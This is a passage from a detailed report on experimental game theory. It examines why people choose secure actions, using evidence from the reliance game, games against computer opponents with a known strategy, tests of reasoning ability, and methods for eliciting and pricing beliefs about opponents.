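The share of students classed as highest-average players almost doubled, from 24 to 45 per cent. Some students whose choices had suggested reasoning about the opponent had searched for information like people working from their own payoffs. But the method checks only whether a student opened the boxes that a rule needs, not whether the student left the others closed. A student classed as a highest-average player may therefore have looked at the opponent's payoffs without using them.

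Eye-tracking requires no clicking, because the payoffs stay visible and a camera records where people look. In 2015, Luca Polonio, Sibilla Di Guida and Giorgio Coricelli used it to sort players by their gaze and found one group who focused on their own payoffs. In a survey of such studies, *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list level-1 as tied for first in that experiment with a rule that picks the outcome with the highest combined payoff for both players.

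The survey ranks the three most common rules in each of eleven analyses, five of which used look-ups or eye movements. The highest-average rule comes first in six and second in three more. Maximin is never in the top three, though some of the studies didn't test for it. It isn't there under time pressure either, when people might be expected to use a rule that needs no arithmetic. The top three in that case were the highest-average rule, the highest-total rule and level 2.

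### When the secure action doesn't have the highest average

If few people follow the maximin rule, secure actions must owe much of their popularity to something else. Di Guida and Devetag's experiment suggests that it is often the average payoff. Sixty students played 30 games as row players, without feedback. In several of these games one action always paid 35. When 35 was also the highest average in the table, and no other cell stood out as attractive to both players, between 73 and 92 per cent of students took it. (The 92 per cent comes from a game in which no other action could ever have paid more.)

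The same students could also get a sure 35 in a coordination game, where another action had an average payoff of 40 or more. That action's minimum payoff was 20 in some versions and 5 in others. Only 8 to 12 per cent took the sure payoff when the minimum was 20, and 18 to 23 per cent when it was 5. Anyone strictly following the maximin rule would have taken the 35 every time, so, mistakes aside, at most about a quarter of these students followed it, and perhaps fewer than a tenth.

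The students were not simply maximising their average, however. In one type of game, the column player's third action was always best for the column player. The row player's payoffs were as follows, with three variants of the top row that all average 35:

| Row player's action | Against column 1 | Against column 2 | Against column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top, steady** | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Top, uneven** | 60 | 20 | 25 |
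| **Top, very uneven** | 80 | 10 | 15 |
| **Middle** | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The share of players choosing Top fell from 80 per cent to 48 and then 33 per cent as its payoffs became more uneven. Choosing the action with the highest average payoff can't explain this, because Top's average stayed the same. Di Guida and Devetag take the fall as evidence that people prefer actions with a high average and little variation, and that they often work with a simplified picture of the game.

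But Top's payoff against column 3, the column a sensible opponent would choose, also fell, from 35 to 25 and then 15. This gave players who thought about the opponent more reason to switch to Bottom. By this report's own calculation, the cognitive hierarchy model with an average level of 1.5 predicts that 79 per cent will choose Top in the steady version and 41 per cent in each of the others. These predictions are close to the observed results, although the model includes no special preference for safety. A level-2 player, who sees a 40 per cent chance of facing someone careless, chooses Top in the steady version, where it always pays 35, and Bottom in the other two.

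The model does much worse when an attractive outcome appears in the table. Di Guida and Devetag changed the cell where Middle meets column 2 so that it gave both players 80. Column 3 was still the column player's best action, so the row player could expect only 5 from Middle. But 38 per cent chose Middle when Top was steady, and the share choosing the sure 35 dropped from 80 to 45 per cent. Some of those who chose Middle may have hoped for cooperation. The rest probably didn't consider the column player's incentives. In this case, neglecting the opponent led people away from the secure action.

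A cleaner test of the worst case holds the average payoffs equal across actions. In one of the games that García-Galocha and colleagues used, each of the row player's actions has an average payoff of 6.56 euros. They then added 5 euros to each of the row player's payoffs against column 1 and subtracted 5 euros from each payoff against column 2. Such transfers keep the averages equal and don't change the equilibrium, in which each player mixes evenly among three actions.

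| Row player's action | Payoffs before | Share before | Payoffs after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6.56, 5.56, 7.56 | 22.5% | 11.56, 0.56, 7.56 | 10.5% |
| **Middle** | 7.56, 6.56, 5.56 | 54.5% | 12.56, 1.56, 5.56 | 20% |
| **Bottom** | 5.56, 7.56, 6.56 | 23% | 10.56, 2.56, 6.56 | 69.5% |

Bottom became the maximin action, and its share tripled, although Top was the best reply to the column players' actual choices by about half a euro. But the column player's payoffs had also changed, making Bottom the most generous action, so kindness might explain the shift. Among column players, for whom the secure and generous actions were different, the secure one rose from 22.5 to 52.5 per cent and the generous one from 20.5 to 31 per cent. In a second variant, the secure action gained among column players, for whom it was also the generous one, but fell from 54.5 to 42 per cent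 among row players. On balance, players seem to give the worst case considerable weight when average payoffs don't settle the choice. A level-1 player with a mild dislike of risk would behave in the same way, so this still doesn't prove that people had no belief about the opponent.

### Maximin as a starting point for other players' reasoning

Even if few people use maximin, others may expect them to. The computer scientists James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown tested models of step-by-step reasoning in which level-0 players lean towards actions that stand out, instead of choosing at random. An action can stand out by having the highest minimum payoff, having the highest maximum payoff or leading to a fair outcome, among other features. The probability of choosing an action depends on a weighted sum of its features. In many cases, these models predicted experimental choices much better than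 models with random level-0 players.

The improvement came from several features together, so it doesn't measure what maximin contributes. It also doesn't show that many people choose by features, because level 0 describes any real level-0 players and also determines what everyone at a higher level expects.

In the reliance game, the two effects would work in different directions. A level-0 player A would lean towards L for its minimum and towards R for its maximum. For player B, l and r have the same minimum, 3, but r has the higher maximum and the higher joint total. A level-0 B who judged by these features would therefore choose r more than half the time. More sophisticated As would expect fewer mistakes from B, so they would have less reason to choose L.

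### How well the simple rules do

People might keep using a rule that ignores the opponent because it works. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig tested this by having ten decision rules play one another in simulations. The rules included the three own-payoff rules, levels 2 and 3, random choice, and a pure-strategy equilibrium player who chose at random if a game had no such equilibrium. The games had 2 to 20 actions per player and random payoffs centred on zero. Up to 80 per cent of the payoffs were missing, so the players had to guess them. They ran 25,000 games for each combination of settings.

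The sets of games also differed in whether what was good for one player tended to be good for the other, tended to be bad for the other, or had no connection. The table gives the average payoff against all ten rules and against the worst opponent among them.

| Rule | All opponents: unrelated interests | Shared interests | Conflicting interests | Worst opponent: unrelated interests | Shared interests | Conflicting interests |
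|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | 16.5 | 23.7 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| **Highest average** | 25.7 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | −23.5 |
| **Maxmax** | 14.2 | 32.2 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 10.8 | −8.6 |
| **Level 2** | 23.3 | 38.5 | 12.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 | −39.1 |
| **Equilibrium** | 18.7 | 43.1 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 9.4 | −8.7 |

Against the whole field, the highest-average rule beats maximin whatever the players' interests. Maximin does particularly badly when interests are shared, because it protects against harm from an opponent who would rather help. It also ignores most of the information in a large table, using only one of each action's ten payoffs when there are ten columns.

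When interests conflict, maximin has the highest payoff of the ten rules against the worst opponent, except in games with two actions per player, where the equilibrium rule does better. This result is partly due to the selection of opponents. The level-2 player by definition best-replies to the highest-average rule, which usually hurts that rule in a conflict, but none of the ten rules best-replies to maximin. A player who expected maximin might do it more harm.

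Whether the highest-average rule beats level 2 also depends on the games. Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculated what each rule would have earned against their students' actual choices. The maximin rule would have earned 84 per cent of what level 2 would have, and the highest-average rule 86 per cent. Most of their games gave at least one player an action that was always best, which makes it useful to check the opponent's payoffs. In the simulations, by contrast, about half of the games with up to five actions contained a dominated action, but only 8 per cent of those with ten actions did.

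### Ignoring an opponent who seems unpredictable

A player might ignore the opponent's payoffs on purpose, having decided that a stranger's choice can't be predicted. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that their highest-average type could be a strategic player with very vague beliefs. If so, strategic uncertainty would explain these choices after all.

Their data make this hard to accept as a general explanation. In the game with payoffs of 75 or 42 from Top and 48 or 89 from Bottom, Left was the opponent's best action whatever the other player chose. Bottom is both the maximin choice and the highest-average choice, but it has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of Left is below about 64 per cent. In two-action games of this kind, players with such an action took it 88 per cent of the time. At that rate Top averages about 71 points and Bottom about 53. Yet students in the other role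 made the choice that corresponds to Bottom in 46 of 144 decisions, nearly a third. They could have predicted the opponent's choice fairly well by comparing the opponent's four payoffs.

The students could probably have made the comparison. Costa-Gomes and colleagues taught another group some game theory and paid them for finding the equilibrium, and they chose correctly in 23 of 24 decisions in these games. (Many recruits had failed the entrance test for that group, so the 12 whose results count were probably quicker than average.)

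A weaker version of the reply is more plausible. People may have learned from experience that guessing at strangers' motives rarely helps, and so formed a habit of looking only at their own payoffs. The simulations show why such a habit could last. Uncertainty about opponents would then explain why someone has the habit, but not why they follow it against an opponent whose best action is obvious. Someone who ignores opponents only because they are unpredictable should stop when they learn what this one will do, for example when it is a computer with a known strategy, while someone acting from habit might continue.

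## What happens when the opponent is a computer with a known strategy

Hanaki and colleagues ran this comparison with the reliance game. Some As played against another person, and others played against a computer program. The experimenters told the second group in advance that the program always chose r. With the program as B, R pays 10 for certain and L pays 9.75 or 8.50, so doubt about B can no longer justify choosing L.

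The experiment used four versions of the game. Versions 1 and 2 are described above. Versions 3 and 4 keep A's payoffs but change B's, so that playing l after R costs B 1.50 instead of 0.25, and both players earn 10 if A plays R and B plays r.

| | A's payoff from L | A's payoff from R if B plays l, r | B's payoff if A plays L | B's payoff after R from l, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 9.75 | 3.00, 10.00 | 3.00 | 4.75, 5.00 |
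| **Version 2** | 8.50 | 6.50, 10.00 | 3.00 | 4.75, 5.00 |
| **Version 3** | 9.75 | 3.00, 10.00 | 8.50 | 8.50, 10.00 |
| **Version 4** | 8.50 | 6.50, 10.00 | 8.50 | 8.50, 10.00 |

Nearly 400 people, most of them students, took part in Paris. Each played one version of the game against one kind of opponent. Each version had 30 As in the human condition and 40 in the computer condition (38 in version 4). After a short quiz on the rules, participants played ten rounds in a fixed role, and an A in the human condition met a different B each time. Players learned only their own payoff after each round, and at the end the experimenters paid them for one round drawn at random. The instructions for the two conditions differed only in what they said about B. In the computer condition they stated, in bold, that "the computer chooses r at each round, without exception".

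### How much secure play survives

The table gives averages over the ten rounds. The last column is the share of L against the computer divided by the share of L against people.

| | Reliance on a human B | Reliance on the computer | Share of secure play that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 49% | 77% | 45% |
| **Version 2** | 73% | 77% | 84% |
| **Version 3** | 45% | 69% | 56% |
| **Version 4** | 74% | 87% | 52% |

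Hanaki and colleagues give reliance on human Bs in version 4 as 74 per cent in one passage and 77 per cent in another. The table uses 74 per cent, which agrees with the breakdown of outcomes for the same sessions in *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment* (Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues, 2016). With 77 per cent, the surviving share would be 58 per cent.

Averaged over the four versions, A players chose L about 40 per cent of the time against people and 23 per cent of the time against the computer, so more than half of the secure play remained when there was no doubt about what the opponent would do. An early version of the paper, *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Uncertainty in a Simple Dominance Solvable Game* (2013), attributed coordination failures in equal parts to strategic uncertainty and to bounded rationality, meaning limits on people's own reasoning.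 Versions 2 and 3 came later, in early 2014, so the equal split must rest on versions 1 and 4, where it is about right. It doesn't hold in version 2, where the small rise in reliance could be due to chance.

The differences between versions make sense if doubt about B matters most where it is a good reason for choosing L. In versions 1 and 3, A needs to be 96.4 per cent sure that B will choose r, and certainty raised reliance by 28 and 24 points. In versions 2 and 4, A needs to be only 57.1 per cent sure, and certainty raised reliance by 4 and 13 points. No single figure deserves much weight, though. B's payoffs shouldn't matter when B is a computer, so A faces the same decision in versions 1 and 3, and the same decision in versions 2 and 4. Reliance on the computer still differed by 8 points within the first pair and 9 within the second.

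Averages also hide a change in how people played. In version 2, only 30 per cent of As relied on human Bs in all ten rounds, but about 65 per cent relied on the computer in all ten. In version 1, the share who always relied on B rose from 10 to 50 per cent. Certainty therefore changed many people's behaviour in version 2, but a minority offset this by choosing the sure payoff, L, more often. By an original calculation, As who sometimes chose L in version 2 did so about two thirds of the time against the computer and about 40 per cent of the time against people.

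A fixed rule that ignores the opponent, such as maximin or choosing the highest average, picks L in all four versions whatever B is, so it doesn't explain why many As switched away from L partway through. Reliance on the computer in version 3 rose from 50 per cent in the first round to 78 per cent in the last. The As had nothing to learn about the computer, so they must have been learning something about the game, perhaps just that they could trust the announcement.

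Some A players may not have believed the announcement. Their doubt could explain many of the L choices in versions 1 and 3, where a player who thinks the announcement only 90 per cent likely to be true, and expects l if it is false, should choose L. It explains very few in version 2, where A would have to think l more than 42 per cent likely. Yet A players chose L against the computer equally often in versions 1 and 2.

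The cognitive hierarchy model expects the computer to make a much bigger difference. If B certainly plays r, everyone above level 0 should rely, and only the coin-tossing level-0 players should ever choose L. With an average level of 1.5, that is 89 per cent reliance in every version. The first round is the fairest comparison, because the model describes people new to a game:

| | First-round reliance on a human B | Model's prediction | First-round reliance on the computer | Model's prediction |
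|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 23% | 11% | not listed | 89% |
| **Version 2** | 50% | 55% | 70% | 89% |
| **Version 3** | 30% | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| **Version 4** | 50% | 55% | not listed | 89% |

Against people, the model is within 5 points in versions 2 and 4 and too low in the other two. It is less accurate in predicting how choices change when a computer replaces the human opponent. In version 3 it predicts a jump of 78 points, but the actual jump was 20. The model attributes choices of the sure payoff in version 2 to doubts about B, but 30 per cent of As chose it when they had no grounds for doubt, so the close match there is weaker support for the model than it looks.

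### Whether the doubts about human Bs were justified

Against human opponents, L was the better action in version 3, as in version 1. Bs in version 3 played r 92 per cent of the time, still below the threshold, so relying on B averaged 9.44 against a sure 9.75 from L. In version 4, as in version 2, relying on B was better, averaging 9.79 against a sure 8.50.

An A who knew how Bs behaved would have chosen L in every round of versions 1 and 3. In fact, As relied nearly half the time, and in version 1 relying lowered their expected payoff by more than a euro each time. They also relied more often with experience, from 23 per cent in the first round of version 1 to 59 per cent in rounds 5 to 7. I suspect the feedback is responsible. An A who relies sees 10 four times out of five and may take this as confirmation, although that isn't often enough to make relying better than L. An A who plays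 L gets 9.75 whatever B does and learns nothing about B.

When the cost of a mistake to B players rose from 0.25 to 1.50, the share choosing r rose from 81 to 92 per cent between versions 1 and 3, and from 81 to 94 per cent between versions 2 and 4. A players' reliance barely changed. It was 49 per cent in version 1 and 45 per cent in version 3, and 73 per cent in version 2 and 74 per cent in version 4.

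This is awkward for any account in which A thinks about B. If A takes the sure payoff because B might be careless, A should worry less when carelessness costs B six times as much. A partial defence is that an A with accurate beliefs would not have behaved differently, since Bs' reliability stayed below the higher threshold and above the lower one. But As clearly didn't all have accurate beliefs, or they would all have chosen L in version 1. If about half relied on B because they were more than 96.4 per cent sure of B and the rest were less sure, a general rise in confidence should have moved some of the rest above that threshold. With 30 As in each version, the experiment could have missed a shift of about ten percentage points, but not a large one.

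Some earlier American subjects did take B into account. Goeree and Holt's As relied on B much more when a mistake was expensive for B, and *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others* contains an even clearer case. In one of Beard and Beil's treatments, A could take a sure 9.75, which gave B 3, or rely on B, who then chose between r (10 for A, 5 for B) and l (3 for each). In this treatment, 47 per cent of As took the sure payoff. The share rose to 86 per cent in another treatment, where the only change was that B got 6 instead of 3 when A took the sure payoff, so that relying on B made B worse off.

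Neither A's payoffs nor B's reason to choose r had changed. Either As didn't want to harm B for the sake of a quarter, or they expected B to resent it and retaliate. But in both treatments, every B whom an A relied on chose r.

In Beard and Beil's experiment, multiplying every payoff by six barely changed the rate of secure play (67 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the original game). Lowering the sure payoff from 9.75 to 9.00 also made almost no difference (65 per cent), although it quadrupled what A gave up by playing it safe. Only the cut to 7.00 had a large effect. The confidence in B that A needs to justify taking the risk is 96, 86 and 57 per cent for the three sure payoffs, so these results are what we would expect if few As had a confidence between 86 and 96 per cent. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts 70 per cent secure play when the sure payoff is 9.00, close to the observed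 65 per cent.

The format of the game seems to matter less. In David Cooper and John Van Huyck's version, which had a threshold of 50 per cent, 27 per cent of As took the sure payoff when the game appeared as a table and 21 per cent did when it appeared as a sequence of moves. About 85 per cent of Bs chose r in both formats.

### What else a computer takes away

Replacing B with a computer removes A's uncertainty about B's play, but it also removes any feelings the players have about each other's earnings. Against a person, an A who likes to help others has a reason to play R, since B gains 2.00 from it in version 1, and an A who wants to deprive B of that gain has a reason to play L. Neither reason applies against a computer. The first motive makes the measured effect of uncertainty too small, and the second makes it too large.

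Envy could also matter, since it would give A a sensible reason for caution. In version 1, r gives A 10 and B 5, whereas l gives A 3 and B 4.75. A player B who resents being behind can erase A's lead of 5 by giving up 0.25. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, B would choose l if each euro off A's lead were worth slightly over 5 cents to B, provided B doesn't mind being ahead (calculated for this report).

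Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn tested whether envy explains Bs' careless choices by comparing version 1 with a game in which A could take 9.75, leaving B with 5, or rely on B. If B then played r, both got 10, and if B played l, A got 5 and B got 9.75. Here l costs B money and creates inequality, so no one who dislikes inequality would choose it. Over ten rounds, Bs nevertheless chose r slightly less often than in version 1, 73 per cent of the time against 81, though the difference could easily be chance. Two of the 30 Bs played l in every round. Envy therefore does not explain the carelessness.

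As did seem to expect something from the equal payoffs at first. In the first round 47 per cent relied, twice as many as in version 1, and Beard and Beil had earlier found the same doubling, from 34 to 69 per cent, when they introduced these payoffs. But the advantage didn't last. Over all ten rounds reliance was 46 per cent with equal payoffs and 49 per cent in version 1. (Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn also print 43 per cent for the first of these, but their round-by-round figures and their outcomes both give 46.)

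Apart from motives, the two settings also differ in how much reasoning A has to do. Against a person, A has to work out from B's payoffs that r is better for B, whereas against the computer, A is told what B will do. Someone who never took that step, and chose L because it has the better average, might switch to R on being told. That switch would count as an effect of strategic uncertainty, even though this A had never wondered about B. So the rise in reliance combines real doubt with A's failure to reason about B, and doubt alone may cause less of the secure play than the table above suggests.

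### Reasoning ability

To find out who keeps choosing L against a computer, Hanaki and colleagues gave the players of versions 2 and 3 a Raven's test after the game. Players had up to ten minutes to complete 16 patterns of pictures, choosing the missing piece for each. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without prior knowledge.

| Correct answers | Rounds (of 10) relying on a human B | Rounds relying on the computer | Share of secure play that survives |
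|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 7** | 5.0 | 5.4 | 92% |
| **More than 10** | 5.8 | 8.8 | 29% |

High and low scorers played similarly against people. Once they knew what B would do, the high scorers gave up most of their secure choices and the low scorers gave up almost none, so the same choice of L seems to have had different causes in the two groups. The middle group also reacted to the computer, and played against it much as the high scorers did. If ability made no difference to how people react to the computer, a gap this large between high and low scorers would appear about one time in twenty, so the evidence is only suggestive. The low scorers' average of close to five rounds in ten is also what tossing a coin would produce, so they may not have followed any rule.

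The high scorers' figure of 5.8 pools version 2, where relying on people was the better choice, with version 3, where it wasn't. A player who always made the better choice would have relied on people in ten rounds of version 2 and none of version 3, an average of five. It is therefore hard to tell from the pooled figure whether the high scorers understood the game and were being sensibly cautious.

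The companion study of fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection uses the same sessions but also examines Bs, and it adds the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. For example, a notebook and a pencil cost 1.10 euros together, and the notebook costs 1 euro more than the pencil. Many people say the pencil costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

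For each additional correct answer on the Raven's test, As facing the computer were about 4 percentage points more likely to rely on it, and Bs were about 3 points more likely to play r. The score did not reliably predict what As did when facing people. The result for Bs suggests that A has reason to worry that some people don't think carefully. B can see that r is never worse than l without guessing what A will do, so a B who plays l has probably not thought it through, and the Bs who played l tended to score lower on the test.

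The Cognitive Reflection Test was a worse predictor than the Raven's test. It predicted Bs' choices to some extent on its own, but added little once Hanaki and colleagues took the Raven's score into account, and it didn't predict As' choices at all. Two earlier comparisons, one of them in guessing games, had found the opposite. The test may have been too hard for this group, or the 30 seconds too short. Seventy per cent of participants got no question right, so the test couldn't distinguish among them.

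Raven's is the better test, but the Raven's score, gender, the version and the round together accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in As' choices against the computer.

### The same split in other experiments

Experimenters have used computer opponents in other games to separate strategic uncertainty from the mistakes that remain when the opponent is predictable, which they usually call confusion. They often found that the two contributed about equally. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (Fehr and Tyran, 2000), groups of four repeatedly set prices, and partway through the experimenters introduced a shock that should have lowered all prices at once. Prices fell too slowly. Fehr and Tyran compared these groups with individuals who played against rational programs to estimate how much of the delay came from people's own errors and how much from their doubts about whether others would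 adjust. According to Hanaki and colleagues, each accounted for about half.

Researchers have also used computer players to separate kindness from confusion in public-good games, where each member of a group can pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Giving money to a computer isn't kind, so any contributions that remain must be mistakes. These studies attributed up to about half of all contributions to confusion. Using computer players can therefore remove kindness in one game and uncertainty about the opponent in another, and it usually removes some of both.

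The most detailed split comes from an asset market. In *It is not just confusion! Strategic uncertainty in an experimental asset market*, Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa had groups of six trade an asset that paid 12 units of experimental money in each of ten periods and was then worthless. Its value therefore started at 120 and fell by 12 each period, as a table given to every participant showed. In such markets, prices usually stray far from the value. Before trading began, participants forecast the price in all ten periods. Some traded with five other people, while others traded with five programs that the experimenters told them would always offer to buy and sell at exactly the asset's value.

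The median participant's forecasts were off by 58 per cent of the asset's average value (about 38 units a period) with human partners and by 32 per cent (about 21 units) with the programs. Because participants could have no doubt about how the programs would play, Akiyama and colleagues attribute the 32 per cent to confusion. Confusion therefore accounts for 54 per cent of the error with human partners, and they attribute the other 46 per cent to strategic uncertainty.

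This subtraction assumes that people are equally confused in both markets. But the instructions about the programs might have cleared up some confusion about the asset's value, just as the announcement in the reliance game may have left A with less to work out.

As in the reliance game, the computer had the most effect on people who did well on a reasoning test, in this case the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants at the University of Tsukuba averaged two correct answers out of three. Among those with a perfect score, confusion made up 32 per cent of the error and strategic uncertainty 68 per cent. Among those with lower scores, replacing human partners with programs had no significant effect. With human partners, the perfect scorers' forecasts were as far from the asset's value as everyone else's. Akiyama and colleagues suggest that the perfect scorers understood the asset but expected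 others not to, so their doubts about others added as much error as their own understanding removed.

Akiyama and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Cheung and colleagues that varied what traders knew about each other without using computer opponents. In some markets, all the traders were thoroughly trained in how the asset's value falls. If they didn't know that the others had been trained too, prices strayed as far from the value as they did without training. Prices came much closer to it when everyone knew that everyone had been trained. In that market, doubt about whether others understood was enough to sustain the mispricing among people who understood the value themselves.

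## Whether beliefs or aversion to depending on others account for secure choices

Asking people what they expect others to do is a direct way to find out whether they play safe because they doubt others. Suppose an A in the reliance game puts the chance of r at 90 per cent and chooses L. In version 1, where relying on B is the better choice only if that chance is above 96.4 per cent, L is a best reply to the belief. In version 2, where the threshold is 57.1 per cent, it isn't. An A with the same belief who chooses L in version 2 must dislike depending on B, follow a rule that doesn't depend on the belief, or have made a mistake.

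### Paying for accurate beliefs

Experimenters usually pay people for stating accurate beliefs, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule. If A states a chance $q$ of r, A receives $M[1-(1-q)^2]$ if B plays r and $M[1-q^2]$ if B plays l, where $M$ is the largest possible payment. If A really thinks the chance is $p$, the average payment is

$$M\left[1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2\right]$$

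This is highest when $q = p$, so anyone who cares only about the average payment should tell the truth.

A risk-averse person does better by stating a probability closer to one half, which narrows the gap between the two payments. By an original calculation, someone whose utility is the square root of the payment and who is 98 per cent sure of r should state about 94 per cent. In version 1 that is enough to mislead an experimenter, because the threshold with that degree of risk aversion is 97.2 per cent, so A's real belief is above it and the stated one is below. If A chose L purely from dislike of depending on B, the stated belief would make the choice look like the result of reasonable doubt about B.

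Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, used a variant in which more accurate answers raise the chance of winning a fixed prize. Attitudes to risk then don't matter, because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize. Earlier research had found that people who know the exact incentives still shade their answers towards the middle, so Bruttel and colleagues told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, and provided the details on request.

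People might also use their stated beliefs as insurance. A player A who relies on B to play r could understate the chance of r, to earn something if B plays l. Experimenters prevent this by paying much less for beliefs than for choices, or by paying for only one of the two, picked at random.

Many experimenters ask how many of ten opponents would choose each action, because people seem to find frequencies easier than probabilities. That question is too coarse for version 1, where an answer of nine implies L, an answer of ten implies R, and A can't report a belief in between. Games whose threshold beliefs are further from certainty give a better test.

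### Choices that stated beliefs don't justify

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play unfamiliar games once and state their beliefs about what their opponents would do, and found that the choices often didn't fit the beliefs. In their experiment and similar ones, between 54 and 67 per cent of choices were best replies to the player's stated beliefs. Choosing at random among three actions would give a best reply 33 per cent of the time.

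Researchers at the University of Nottingham tried to make people's choices fit their beliefs more often by having them think first. They gave 100 students eight games with three actions per player and payoffs from £0 to £10. Before choosing, each student ranked the game's possible pairs of payoffs from best to worst and estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each action. Both answers stayed on the screen while the student chose. Even so, only 54 per cent of choices had the highest expected payoff given the student's beliefs. Judging the choices by the student's ranking instead of by money raised this to 57 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from the 44 students whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payoffs. Their rate rose from 54 to 61 per cent.

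Most students expected opponents to choose like a level-1 player, who takes the action with the highest average payoff. The best reply to such an opponent is the level-2 action. But the students chose the level-1 action 50 per cent of the time and the level-2 action 41 per cent of the time, though in some games the two are the same. Many of them predicted that others would ignore their opponents, then chose as if they were doing so themselves.

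Students were also less likely to choose their best reply when it could yield the lowest payoff in the game. The odds were about 60 per cent lower, so a student who would otherwise have chosen it 65 per cent of the time would do so only 43 per cent of the time. Whether the best reply could yield the highest payoff made no detectable difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the students' rankings, so dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't explain it. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the overall mismatch either. Allowing for it left the average rate at 54 per cent, because it improved the match in some games and worsened it in others.

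Some of the mismatch is probably imprecision. Students chose their best reply more often when the alternatives were much worse, and those who didn't choose it gave up £2 of expected payoff on average.

Secure choices that beliefs don't justify are easier to count in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In these games, as in zero-sum games, the secure action is also the equilibrium action. *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* reports an experiment in which 80 students at University College London played ten such games, each with payoffs totalling £12. They chose the equilibrium action 80 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent of their choices were best replies to their stated beliefs. In the two games where neither player had a dominated action, 73 per cent of choices were secure but only 51 per cent of all choices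 were best replies. So at least 22 per cent of choices in those games were secure but not supported by the player's stated beliefs.

In another of the games, 8 of 40 row players took an action that paid them the same amount whatever the opponent did, although a different action always paid more. No belief about the opponent justifies this choice, and neither does the maximin rule, because the better action also had the higher minimum payoff. These players may have liked knowing what they would get.

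### Whether asking people changes what they do

If people play safe because they haven't thought about the opponent, asking them about the opponent should change their choices. In the constant-sum experiment, half the students stated their beliefs in each game just before choosing. The other half made their choices in all ten games before learning that they would be asked about their beliefs. The two groups' choices did not differ detectably, but with ten students per role in each session, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

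The Nottingham researchers gave the same eight games to 94 other students, who chose actions without first ranking the payoffs or stating their beliefs. These students took the equilibrium action 31 per cent of the time and the level-1 action 46 per cent of the time, compared with 27 and 50 per cent for the students who had done both tasks first. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox found some effects of asking for beliefs in 2004, and other studies have found that the effect depends on the game.

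If asking about beliefs leaves play unchanged, experimenters can ask without distorting choices. But that result would also cast doubt on the idea that secure players have merely overlooked the opponent, since being asked should correct the oversight. The Nottingham students had their own predictions in front of them, and nearly half of their choices still didn't follow from those predictions.

### Beliefs that don't fit into one number

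A dislike of unknown odds could explain these failures without implying that the players made mistakes. Suppose that an A in version 2 thinks the chance of r could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent but, asked for a single number, writes 75. At 75 per cent, relying on B averages about 9.13 against a sure 8.50 from L, so choosing L looks like a mistake. But L is the right choice for a player who judges each action by its worst odds. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would therefore fail the test by choosing the safe action, as many of the Nottingham students did. So would someone who just avoids the lowest payoff on the screen.

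Colin Camerer and Risto Karjalainen looked for this kind of reluctance in 1994 by measuring the probabilities people attached to an event and to its opposite. Suppose A values a bet on r like a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and a bet on l like one with a 10 per cent chance. These add up to 90 per cent, and the missing 10 points would reflect A's reluctance to bet on B at all. Bruttel and colleagues consider the method fragile because it can produce contradictory answers and doesn't clearly separate what people believe from what they dislike.

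### Putting a price on depending on others

Another approach is to find the sure sum a person would accept instead of playing a game. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2009) offered people a choice between a sure payoff and an option that paid €15 if enough others chose it and nothing otherwise. They varied the sure payoff from €1.50 to €15 and recorded the amount at which each person switched to it. Someone who switches at €9, and also values a two-thirds chance of €15 at €9, is treating the other players like a lottery that pays off with probability two-thirds.

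But the person may dislike relying on others despite thinking they are 80 per cent likely to cooperate. The switching point alone can't separate beliefs from this dislike. Bruttel and colleagues also point out that the sure payoff is part of the game. Raising it tempts the other players too, so each sure payoff creates a different game with a different chance that others will cooperate.

Their own experiment, with 228 participants in Berlin, separates pricing from the game. Each participant chose an action in two games, estimated how many of ten others would choose each action, and then stated the lowest sure sum they would accept instead of playing each action. A computer drew a random amount. If it was at least as high as the stated sum, the participant received the drawn amount. Otherwise, the participant played the action. The stated sum affects whether the sale happens but not the price,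 so participants have no reason to exaggerate it. It also doesn't affect the opponent's payoffs or choices.

The table gives one player's payoffs in euros. In the stag hunt, both players do best by taking the riskier action together. In the entry game, the riskier action pays off only if the other player avoids it.

| Own action | Stag hunt: other plays safer | Stag hunt: other plays riskier | Entry game: other plays safer | Entry game: other plays riskier |
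|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safer** | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| **Riskier** | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The participants also priced lotteries with the same payoffs, some with known chances and some with unknown chances generated from Berlin weather records. Comparing a participant's price for an action with their price for a lottery at the odds they had stated controls for their beliefs and their attitude to ordinary risk. Bruttel and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to two factors: a general liking or dislike for the source of the uncertainty, and optimism or pessimism. An optimist gives the better payoff more weight than its stated probability, and a pessimist gives it less.

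| Source of uncertainty | Pessimistic, neutral, optimistic | Averse, neutral, fond | Median shift in weight on the better payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery with unknown chances** | 58, 14, 53 | 58, 14, 53 | 0 |
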